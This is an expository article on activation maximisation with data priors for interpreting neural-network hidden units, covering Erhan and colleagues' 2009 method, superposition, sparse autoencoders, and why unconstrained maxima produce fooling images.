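# Activation maximisation with a data prior for interpreting the hidden units of a neural network

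## Hidden units and what it means to interpret one

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of a scene. It does this in many small steps, and its hidden units carry out the intermediate ones. Each hidden unit outputs a number, called its activation, for every input. Training determines which inputs make the activation high, so engineers have to find this out afterwards. One method is activation maximisation, which searches for the input that makes a chosen unit's activation as large as possible. With a data prior, a term or restriction that favours realistic inputs, the search is more likely to return something people can recognise.

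In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a version of VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150, one of 512 in the last convolutional layer, activates strongly on photographs of aeroplanes. The training labels covered airfields, hangars and runways, but not aeroplanes. To test the unit, the team classified a labelled photograph from ImageNet as an aeroplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded 23.4. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing scores 50%.

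So "aeroplane detector" is a fair but rough name for unit 150. The team also took scene photographs and compared the regions where the unit was in the top 1% of its range with the outlines of aeroplanes. The two shared only 9.0% of their combined area, but the team required only 4% to list a unit under a concept.

Units like this one affect the network's output. Bau and colleagues switched off the four units most important for recognising ski resorts, which respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees, and accuracy on ski resorts fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, but hardly changed accuracy over all 365 scene types.

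Neuroscientists call the input that most excites a cell its preferred stimulus. *The life of the cortical column* retells how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel came upon one in 1958, when a cell in a cat's visual cortex fired "like a machine gun" as they changed a slide. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) use neural-network models of monkey neurons to look for preferred stimuli, by synthesising images and by ranking 1.2 million photographs.

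### From a photograph to one number

Units sit in layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. A single unit, or neuron, multiplies each incoming number $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results together with a constant $b$, and passes the total through a fixed function $\sigma$:

$$h = \sigma\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. A high output from an earlier unit raises this unit's total if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts only the weights and constants. Repeated over many layers, this simple arithmetic can produce quite specific detectors. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traces how, in another image classifier called InceptionV1, a unit for dog heads draws on earlier units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and a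 unit for cars draws on units for wheels and windows.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which one small set of weights, the kernel, slides across the whole image. It produces a grid of numbers, one for each position, which researchers call a channel or an activation map. In an example from *Summit* (2019), a kernel that detects edges produces large values wherever the image has an edge. One can study a single cell of the grid, which is a neuron tied to one position, or the whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential article on synthesising images for units, mostly uses channels, and unit 150 is also a channel.

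Ranking inputs by a channel therefore requires reducing its grid of values to one number. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) compares several rules for doing this. The maximum over the grid measures how strongly the pattern appears at its best position, so one small patch can decide the result. The mean measures how much of the pattern the image contains, but it can't distinguish a strong response in one place from a weak response spread across the image. For example, if a four-cell grid holds 8, 0, 0, 0 for one image and 2, 2, 2, 2 for another, the maxima are 8 and 2, but both means are 2. Reporting the standard deviation alongside the mean would distinguish the two images, but that again leaves two numbers instead of one. Bau and colleagues used the maximum for their aeroplane test. The same choice arises in text models, where a unit outputs one number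 per token (a word or piece of a word). Whichever rule is used, $s(x)$ denotes the resulting number for an input $x$.

### The gradient with respect to the input

Training relies on gradients. For each weight, back-propagation computes how much a small change in that weight would change the network's error on the training examples, working backwards from the output layer by layer. The training program then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

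The same procedure can answer a different question. As Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain, one can hold the weights fixed at their trained values and differentiate with respect to the image instead. Their formulas concern the score of an output class, but nothing changes for a hidden unit. Near a given image $x_0$,

$$s(x) \approx s(x_0) + g^\top (x - x_0), \qquad g = \left.\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

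The input gradient $g$ has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries. An entry of 0.3 means that raising that colour value a little raises the activation by about 0.3 times as much. Large entries, positive or negative, mark the pixels where a small change affects the activation most.

The approximation holds only close to $x_0$, because the network as a whole is far from linear. The gradient also describes how the activation changes, not the activation itself. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a car detector, where the gradient shows what would make an image more or less of a car rather than what makes it a car. However, a search that moves uphill in small steps needs to know how the activation changes.

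### The data distribution and Bayes' rule

A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, each with 256 levels, so there are $256^{150528}$ possible images, a number more than 362,000 digits long. Almost all of them look like the static on an untuned television. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes real images as a small subset of the possible ones and nearly all the rest as meaningless noise. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) likewise treats the probability of images as highly concentrated.

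The data distribution, $p(x)$, describes how likely each input $x$ is to occur among ordinary inputs, such as photographs. It is high for a few inputs and practically zero for the rest. Nobody can write down a formula for it, but researchers have datasets sampled from it and models fitted to those samples. The network does not check whether an input is likely under $p(x)$, so it returns an activation for static just as it does for a photograph.

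Bayes' rule connects $p(x)$ with what a classifier computes. Let $y$ stand for a label such as "aeroplane". A classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the label given the image. The probability of meeting the image and the label together is $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, and it is equally $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Setting the two equal and dividing by $p(y)$ gives

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(x)}{p(y)}$$

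or, in logarithms,

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(y)$$

The last term does not depend on $x$, so anyone looking for the most probable image with a given label can ignore it.

The two remaining terms can rank two images in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier gives "aeroplane" a probability of 0.99 for some patch of static and 0.90 for an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane, and the photograph is a million times likelier to occur. The static has the higher $p(y \mid x)$, but $p(x \mid y)$ is about 900,000 times as large for the photograph as for the static.

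A hidden unit's activation is not a probability, so it cannot be used directly as $p(y \mid x)$. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) instead use the softmax function, which divides the exponential of the unit's activation by the sum of the exponentials across the layer. The result lies between 0 and 1 and can stand in for $p(y \mid x)$. It is high only when the unit is more active than the other units in its layer, so maximising it is slightly different from maximising the activation itself.

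### Interpretation and explanation

Montavon and colleagues define an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept into a domain that people can make sense of. Images and texts are such domains because people can view or read them, but lists of numbers that stand for words and sequences of undocumented symbols are not. They define an explanation as the collection of features in a single example that contributed to the network's decision. They illustrate this with a photograph that a network classifies as "boat", in which the pixels that support the decision are highlighted in red.

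An interpretation of unit 150 would be a picture or phrase that conveys what raises its activation in general. An explanation would show which part of a particular photograph, perhaps a wing, raised it.

Others make much the same distinction in different words. Bau and colleagues separate what a network responds to from where in an image the response comes from, and *Feature Visualization* contrasts its subject with "attribution". But Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and instead sort methods by whether they cover one input, a group of similar inputs or the whole network.

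Montavon and colleagues were mainly concerned with output classes, and said that they did not aim to explain a network's internal representations. Their definition can be applied to hidden units, but hidden units don't have names as output classes do. If the picture for "boat" shows only water, anyone can see that something is wrong by comparing the picture with the name. For a hidden unit, the evidence must come from elsewhere.

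Olah and colleagues assembled seven lines of evidence that a family of units in InceptionV1 detects curves. They drew artificial curves and checked that each unit responded only near its own orientation. They rotated photographs and saw that as one unit stopped responding, the next in the family started. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the result closely mimicked the original. They still allowed that some rare, different stimulus might activate the units.

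### Units that respond to several things

That worry is justified for many units, though some variety is harmless. One unit in *Feature Visualization* responds to several kinds of ball, and a single word covers them all. Nguyen and colleagues call such units multifaceted. But unit 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle trait that the cats and cars share. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reserves the word "polysemantic" for units like this one, which respond to unrelated things. People have to judge how unrelated the things must be, so the border is not sharp. Text models have polysemantic units too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

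No single picture can interpret a unit that has several meanings. Such units also make the network's wiring harder to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between their meanings.

Training can produce polysemantic units partly because the features a network represents need not line up with single neurons. A feature can be a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across a layer. Suppose one feature adds $(1, 1)$ to the activations of two neurons and another adds $(1, -1)$. The directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, but the first neuron's activation rises with both and the neuron looks polysemantic.

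The better-known answer is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues explored in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Here the layer represents more features than it has neurons, so their directions must overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features along directions 120 degrees apart. Reading the layer along one direction then picks up minus one half of any other feature that is present. If features are rare and seldom occur together, this interference does little damage, and a ReLU can remove it by setting the negative reading to zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define superposition by overlapping directions rather than by how individual neurons look, because a rotation alone can also make neurons polysemantic. It is less clear how often rotation is the cause. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that this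 would be surprising in layers that apply $\sigma$ to each neuron separately, because features that share a neuron there interfere with each other.

If the features are directions, it makes sense to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to do so. It takes the activations $a$ of one layer, converts them into a longer list $z$, and rebuilds the original from that list:

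$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The sparse autoencoder is trained to produce an accurate copy $\hat{a}$, with a penalty for using many non-zero entries of $z$. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. In image networks the autoencoder often works on one patch of the image at a time. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, take the maximum over patches to get one number per image, as one does for a channel. One can then use the feature's activation as $s(x)$ and differentiate it with respect to the input, as with any other unit.

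Much recent work on vision models, such as *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), studies features instead of neurons in the hope that each feature has one meaning. The evidence for this is mixed. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found features more interpretable than neurons, and several others that found them unstable or fragile. In their own experiments, the standard measures of interpretability did not correlate with one another or with a test of how well a written description of a feature predicts its activations. Shi and colleagues report a more awkward result by Korznikov and colleagues, who found that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

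Researchers also still study neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many units the language model Llama 3.1 8B needs to match verbs to their subjects. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form when about 200 neurons were left running and the others in the same layers were held at their average activation. Sparse autoencoder features did no better. The necessary set was about a hundred times smaller when measured inside the layer, just after each neuron's own non-linear function, than at the layer's output, where the neurons' contributions have already mixed. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reviews later work by Tigges and colleagues, who wrote short descriptions of neurons in the much newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that predict when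 those neurons are strongly active.

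## Activation maximisation as Erhan and colleagues defined it

In 2009, researchers could easily visualise only the first layer of a trained image network. A first-layer unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights form a small image, called a filter. These filters often look like pen strokes in networks trained on handwritten digits and like edges in networks trained on photographs. A second-layer unit takes its input from other units, so its weights do not form an image. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) sought a fast method that would produce images for such units too and work for many types of network.

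### The objective

Their idea was to search for the input that activates a unit most, on the grounds that this input could be a good first approximation to what the unit does. Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and constants in the network, and $h_{ij}(\theta, x)$ for the activation of unit $i$ in layer $j$ on the input $x$, the same quantity as $s(x)$. The search is for

$$x^* = \underset{x \,:\, \|x\| = \rho}{\arg\max}\; h_{ij}(\theta, x)$$

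$x^*$ is the input that activates the unit most among all inputs whose norm is $\rho$. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values of $x$. Training is over by this point, so $\theta$ stays fixed and only $x$ changes.

The networks in the paper pass each unit's total $a$ through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-a})$, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Erhan and colleagues maximise the total itself. The same input maximises both, because the sigmoid always rises with $a$. But the sigmoid is almost flat for large totals, so its gradient there would do very little to guide the search.

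Without the condition on the norm, the problem may have no solution. Doubling every pixel value doubles a first-layer unit's weighted sum, so if the sum is positive, increasing the image's contrast always increases it. With the norm fixed, only a change in the image's pattern can increase the sum. Erhan and colleagues set $\rho$ to the average norm of the images in the dataset. The objective contains no other information about the data, and this is not much, since randomly shuffling a digit's pixels leaves its norm unchanged.

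Neuroscience already had a close relative of this method. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the analysis and interpretation of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, studied model neurons whose output is a quadratic function of the input,

$$g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x + f^\top x + c$$

where $H$ is a matrix, $f$ a vector and $c$ a constant. They computed the input that maximises $g$ at a fixed norm, and usually chose the mean norm of the inputs so that the result would resemble a typical one in this respect. The choice matters. At a very small norm the linear term $f^\top x$ dominates, and at a very large norm the quadratic term does, so one unit can have quite different optimal inputs at different norms.

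The optimum can change with the norm, and there can be more than one. An example is the function $g(x) = x_1 + x_2^2$ of two pixels. At any norm below 0.5, the input that maximises $g$ uses only the first pixel. At norm 10, two inputs maximise $g$, about $(0.5,\ 10)$ and $(0.5,\ -10)$, and both use almost only the second pixel.

Later versions of the objective often drop the norm condition. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues defines the objective without it. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also omits it, and applies the method to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a type of network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. Zhu and Cangelosi stop every search after 1,000 steps, which helps limit how much the image can change.

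### The search

For units beyond the first layer there is generally no formula for $x^*$. The activation can have many peaks as a function of the input, and an uphill search may stop at one that is not the highest. Erhan and colleagues used plain gradient ascent:

1. Fill the starting image with random pixel values, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the image by back-propagation.
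3. Move the image a small step in that direction: $x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \partial h_{ij}/\partial x$.
4. Rescale the image to the required norm: $x \leftarrow \rho\, x/\|x\|$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly increases any more.

The user has to choose the step size $\eta$ and when to stop. In the team's experiments, the same step size worked best for all the units in a layer, which saved a lot of tuning.

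If several random starts lead to different patterns, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging them, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. For their main pictures, they ran nine starts per unit and kept the pattern with the highest activation.

The pixels start between 0 and 1, but the optimisation can move them outside that range. In the published pictures, grey means zero, white means positive and black means negative, although no digit in the dataset has negative pixels. Erhan and colleagues tried keeping the pixels between 0 and 1 for the digits and got worse results. They reasoned that they were looking for something like a filter, which need not be a valid input image.

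### First-layer units

In the first layer the problem has an exact solution. A first-layer unit with weight vector $w$ and constant $b$ has the activation $w^\top x + b$. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $w$ and $x$, then

$$w^\top x + b = \|w\|\,\|x\| \cos\varphi + b = \rho\,\|w\| \cos\varphi + b$$

Only $\varphi$ can still vary, because $w$, $b$ and $\rho$ are all fixed. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero and $x$ points in the same direction as $w$. Hence

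$$x^* = \rho\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}, \qquad h(x^*) = \rho\,\|w\| + b$$

Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 3 and 4, and $\rho$ is 10. The weight vector has length 5, so the best input is $(6, 8)$. Before the constant is added, this input gives $18 + 32 = 50$. The inputs $(8, 6)$ and $(10, 0)$ have the same norm but give 48 and 30.

So the optimal image for a first-layer unit is its own filter at a different contrast. Activation maximisation gives the same picture as the older practice of drawing the weights, and extends that practice to layers where the weights do not form an image. The search is also easy in the first layer, because the gradient equals $w$ at every input and practically any starting image leads to the same answer.

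### Experiments on digits and photographs

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on two types of network with three hidden layers, both of which learn from images without labels.

*A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (Hinton, Osindero and Teh, 2006) introduced the deep belief net, a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. Each machine is a probability model with one layer of visible variables, such as pixels, and one layer of hidden units, with connections only between the two layers. Given the pixels, each hidden unit therefore switches on independently of the others, with a probability equal to the sigmoid of its weighted sum. Given the hidden units, one can draw the pixels in the same way. Training fits the first machine to the images, fixes its weights, and then fits each subsequent machine to the hidden units of the one below. The finished stack can generate new images.

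In the other network, the stacked denoising autoencoder, each layer receives a damaged copy of its input and learns to restore the original. The team damaged the inputs by replacing randomly chosen values with 0 or 1. Restoring them forces the layer to learn regularities in the data, but unlike a deep belief net, the stack has no built-in procedure for generating images.

The team used 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, made by randomly stretching and bending digits from the MNIST collection. They also used 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from photographs of nature. These patches were whitened, which makes neighbouring pixels less correlated.

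Erhan and colleagues were surprised by their main result, which was that most of the nine random starts for a unit led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum activations, even though a third-layer unit's activation is a highly non-convex function of the image. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the units in these networks tend to have a single dominant peak.

The evidence for a single peak is fairly weak. The paper shows only four examples of repeated searches for each dataset and doesn't quantify how similar the resulting patterns are. The nine starting images were also fairly similar to each other. Two images with pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 are typically about 41 degrees apart as vectors, because both are mid-grey on average, whereas two random directions in 784 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The searches therefore all started in one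 region of the possible images and could have missed a peak elsewhere.

The team also tested whether each pattern was specific to its unit. They fed each unit's optimal pattern back into the network and measured how strongly it activated every unit, after correcting for units that respond to many patterns. Each pattern mostly activated the unit it came from, so the search is unlikely to have just found images that activate every unit. The test used only synthetic images, so it doesn't show how the units respond to real digits.

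The patterns became more complex from layer to layer. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced shapes resembling whole digits. On the photograph patches, the deep belief net had second-layer units for striped gratings, and the autoencoder had units for corners in its second and third layers. The deep belief net's first-layer filters for photographs looked poor, and the team said they might have dismissed the network if they had seen only those filters.

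Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010) used the method in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* to visualise a deep belief net after 2.5 million training updates without labels, and again after 7.5 million more with labels. The pictures changed little, and mostly in the third layer. A network trained only with labels had second- and third-layer pictures that were harder to interpret. As before, most random starts gave nearly the same pattern, but the team added that one image per unit "does not do justice" to a non-linear feature, because it leaves out the other patterns that also activate the unit strongly.

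Berkes and Wiskott found some of those patterns by starting from the optimal input and moving along the sphere of inputs with the same norm, in the directions in which the activation fell most slowly. One of their units responded most strongly to a patch of stripes. Sliding the stripes sideways, which took the input 90 degrees around the sphere, left the activation at 99.6% of its maximum. Turning the stripes reduced it to below 80% after 55 degrees. Stanford University's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* extends the procedure to any network by approximating the activation near the optimum with a quadratic function. For a unit like the stripe detector, searches that stop slightly early could return stripes in different positions with almost equal activations, so we can't expect random starts to lead to the same input for every unit.

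### Sampling with one unit switched on

Erhan and colleagues compared activation maximisation with two other methods. One, which was also new, uses a deep belief net's ability to generate images. The researcher fixes, or "clamps", the chosen unit at 1 and looks at the images the network then generates.

To study a unit in layer $j$, one keeps only the first $j$ layers, the top two of which form a restricted Boltzmann machine. Starting from a random state, the program alternately samples layer $j-1$ given layer $j$ and layer $j$ given layer $j-1$, with the chosen unit held at 1. After every 100 rounds, it passes the state of layer $j-1$ down through the lower layers to produce an image. The images are samples from a distribution $p_j(x \mid h_{ij} = 1)$, and the user can view many of them or their average.

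Hinton and colleagues had earlier done this with labels. The University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies* describes a network whose top layer of 2,000 units connects to a layer of 500 units and to ten label units, one per digit. Clamping a label makes the network generate images of that digit. The movies run for 300 rounds from a random state, which is not always long enough for the network to settle on the right digit. Erhan and colleagues' method has the same weakness. It is efficient only if the sampling moves easily between the different images a unit allows, which it doesn't always do.

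On the photograph patches, the samples for a given unit showed much the same pattern. On the digits, each unit's samples seemed to contain one or two kinds of image, so their average looked like a digit or two digits on top of each other.

Under one assumption, Bayes' rule implies that sampling and maximisation give the same answer. In a deep belief net, the probability that a unit is on rises with its activation, so maximising the activation amounts, approximately, to maximising $p(h_{ij} = 1 \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule,

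$$p(h_{ij}=1 \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid h_{ij}=1)\; p(h_{ij}=1)}{p(x)}$$

Suppose clamping the unit always produces the same image, $x^+$. The average of the samples is then $x^+$. The left-hand side also has its maximum at $x^+$, because $p(x \mid h_{ij}=1)$ is zero for any other image, which makes the left-hand side zero there too. The team added that the average and the location of the maximum should still be very similar if the samples cluster tightly enough around $x^+$ compared with the spread of $p(x)$.

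They also said it was easy to imagine the assumption failing. The two methods can then disagree, as the two probabilities did for the patch of static and the aeroplane photograph. For example, a single stroke might activate the unit somewhat more than a whole digit does, while whole digits are far more common under the network's model of the data. Maximisation would then choose the stroke, but the samples would be mostly digits.

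The samples and their averages tended to look like training examples, while maximisation produced what looked like parts of images. Erhan and colleagues thought the parts might describe a unit more accurately, because a sampled digit also reflects all the other units that helped generate it. They saw the methods as complementary, since maximisation produces features from which the viewer has to work out matching examples, and sampling produces examples from which the viewer has to work out shared features.

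Sampling therefore used a model of the data, the deep belief net itself. But sampling works only on networks that can generate images, which rules out ordinary classifiers, whereas maximisation needs only a gradient.

### Adding up the filters of earlier layers

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007) had already used the other method in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*. They drew each second-layer unit as a sum of first-layer filters, each multiplied by the unit's weight for that filter. They trained their network on 14-by-14-pixel patches of photographs, keeping most units inactive most of the time. Most of the second-layer weights were very small, so a few filters accounted for most of each picture. Many pictures showed edges continuing in a line or meeting at a corner. The team also showed the network pairs of lines at different angles, and four typical units each responded most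 when the lines matched the unit's strongest filters.

*Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2009) extended the approach to a third layer. In networks trained on photographs of one type of object, such as faces, second-layer units corresponded to parts of the object and third-layer units to combinations of parts.

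This kind of picture is closely related to the gradient. Take a second-layer unit with weights $v_k$ to first-layer units whose filters are $w_k$, so that $h = \sum_k v_k\, \sigma(w_k^\top x)$ apart from constants, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Then

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x} = \sum_k v_k\, \sigma'(w_k^\top x)\, w_k$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is 0.25 when a first-layer unit's total is zero, and it changes little near zero. So if all the totals are close to zero, the gradient is roughly proportional to $\sum_k v_k w_k$, the weighted sum of filters. At a total of 5 the slope is only about 0.007, and that unit's filter contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Gradient ascent accounts for this by recomputing the slopes at every step, whereas the weighted sum is computed as if they were all equal.

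Erhan and colleagues listed this neglect of the non-linearities as one of the method's drawbacks. Another is that the user must choose how many filters to include, and a picture made from only the strongest few can mislead because it ignores the rest. In their own comparison they used 100 filters, a number they chose by eye.

Erhan and colleagues compared the three methods on second-layer units of deep belief nets. The pictures that different methods produced for the same unit often shared some features. On the digits, the averaged samples almost always had the shape of a digit, while the weighted sums seemed to contain only parts of what maximisation found. Maximisation gave the sharpest patterns, and they considered its results the most interesting. They acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing the methods, so they based this preference on how the pictures looked.

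### Why the paper did not rely on real examples

The simplest way to find an input that activates a unit strongly is to run the dataset through the network and pick out the examples that activate it most. Erhan and colleagues considered this method first, but it was unclear to them how many examples to keep for each unit, or how to combine those examples to learn what they have in common. The unit might also respond to only part of each image, and that part is hard to identify by looking. Nguyen and colleagues later illustrated this with a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the unit might respond to the bird or to the branch.

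Erhan and colleagues then remarked that they had restricted themselves "needlessly" to the training and test sets, and went on to search over all inputs of a given norm. Sixteen years later, Zhu and Cangelosi repeat that remark almost word for word and add that a dataset may not contain the images a unit responds to.

These are reasonable complaints about real examples, but Erhan and colleagues did not consider that restricting the search to the dataset guarantees a realistic input. Without that restriction, the objective has no term for how likely $x$ is under the data distribution. Their indifference to negative pixels shows that they did not think it needed one. The data prior, or "expert" on what inputs look like, was added to activation maximisation later.

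Three years earlier, Berkes and Wiskott had warned that the optimal input may lie where data are rare, in which case other inputs drive the unit more often and may describe it better. An activation far outside the unit's normal range would be one symptom. For some of their quadratic functions, the highest value occurs at a single point that need not have the chosen norm. They suggested using that point only if it fell where data are common, for example in the densest region containing 75% of the inputs. They called the threshold arbitrary and applied the check only to this special case, but it is an early example of judging a candidate by the data distribution as well as by its activation.

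### Larger patches

Erhan and colleagues also reported that the search no longer converged to a single optimum when they enlarged the photograph patches from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 pixels. Sampling worked no better, because with a unit clamped the network generated many different kinds of image, and their average had no clear meaning.

The team blamed the complexity of the data, arguing that the methods might have worked on digits and 12-by-12 patches because these have relatively simple distributions. The objective does not include the data distribution, so in maximisation the data can affect the result only through the weights, with richer data producing units that have more than one peak. The team did not test this explanation further. A 20-by-20 patch has only 400 pixels, and they thought it perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher-layer unit as images grew larger still.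 They expected that convolutional networks would probably allow the same techniques to recover good pictures even from large inputs.

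## Why the input that maximises a unit is often unreadable

On deep image classifiers, Erhan and colleagues' search mostly produces noise, although they expected it to give good pictures on convolutional networks. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and followed the gradient of the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early convolutional classifier AlexNet. CaffeNet classified the final image as a bell pepper, but a person would not recognise it as one. The image is full of high frequencies, meaning abrupt changes from one pixel to the next, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar.

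The same happens with hidden units. According to *Feature Visualization*, a long search tends to show some of what a unit detects, but noise dominates the image even when the step size is carefully tuned.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, measured how confidently networks classify images that people can't recognise, which they called "fooling images". In most of the experiments, they used an evolutionary algorithm that changes images at random and keeps the image the network gives the highest probability for each class.

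They tried two ways of encoding the images. In the direct encoding, each pixel changes separately. In the indirect encoding, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce shapes with symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website had already used the indirect encoding to breed recognisable pictures by picking the ones they liked, and the team had hoped that evolution would do the same.

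| Network and data | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet, photographs in 1,000 classes | indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The images looked nothing like digits, and most looked nothing like the objects in question. AlexNet's median confidence was 88.11%, about what it gives to real photographs. The direct encoding worked worst on AlexNet, but evolution still found images for 45 classes that the network labelled with at least 99% confidence. Gradient ascent on AlexNet's class probabilities also produced mostly unrecognisable images, with confidence reaching 99.99%.

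Many of the indirectly encoded images contain features of their class. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. People who know the label can often see why the network assigned it. The images also partly transfer between networks. Two copies of AlexNet trained from different random weights gave the same label to about 64% of the images evolved using one of them, but both were at least 99% confident for only about 6%.

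Fooling images differ from adversarial examples in where the search starts. An adversarial example is a real photograph, of a school bus for example, changed too slightly for people to notice but enough that the network now labels it "ostrich". The search for a fooling image starts from noise or a blank image and ends far from any photograph. The same gradient ascent can produce both. Zhu and Cangelosi used it to make ResNet50V2 classify a ladybird as a monarch butterfly in 30 steps, without changing any colour value by more than 1% of its range.

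Hidden layers are also vulnerable to adversarial changes. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph until its activations in the last hidden layer nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph. The altered photograph looked almost unchanged to a person.

### Causes of unreadable maxima

One cause is that the objective has no term for realism, and realistic images don't have the highest activations. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) synthesised images for the output classes of a vision transformer while randomly cropping them and adding noise at every step. Without the cropping and noise, the class score rose from about 5 to 11.7, and the images looked less like photographs.

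The size of the input space helps to explain why such images exist. A classifier divides the space of possible images among its classes, so the region for a class can be far larger than the part its training examples occupy. An image deep inside that region may receive higher confidence than any photograph. Nguyen and colleagues gave this as the leading hypothesis for their fooling images. Their results fit it but don't test it directly.

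*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that one network gave some class a probability above 50% for 98.35% of random-noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those images. The paper attributes this to high dimension combined with nearly linear behaviour. Suppose a unit's input gradient has 150,528 entries of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Shifting every colour value by 0.01 in the direction of its entry's sign raises the activation by about 15. Shifts of the same size in random directions typically change it by only about 0.04. A faint pattern can therefore have a large effect if it matches the signs of the gradient, and it would look like noise to a person if those signs vary irregularly from pixel to pixel.

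The calculation assumes the activation stays linear over the whole shift, and there is evidence against linearity as the main explanation. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes two artificial classes of images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. Applying the usual method for making adversarial examples to these classes produces a genuine image of the other class. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along adversarial directions than along random ones. Both papers concern small changes to real inputs, so they are weaker evidence about searches that start from noise.

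Training is also a cause, because it corrects a network only on the training examples and leaves its behaviour elsewhere largely unconstrained. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a ReLU network can become almost certain of a class when an input is scaled up far enough. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its class scores are linear functions of the input. As $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where every class score changes at a constant rate. The lead of the fastest-rising class then grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, if two classes have scores $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the leading class has a probability of 73% at $\alpha = 1$ and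 99.3% at $\alpha = 5$.

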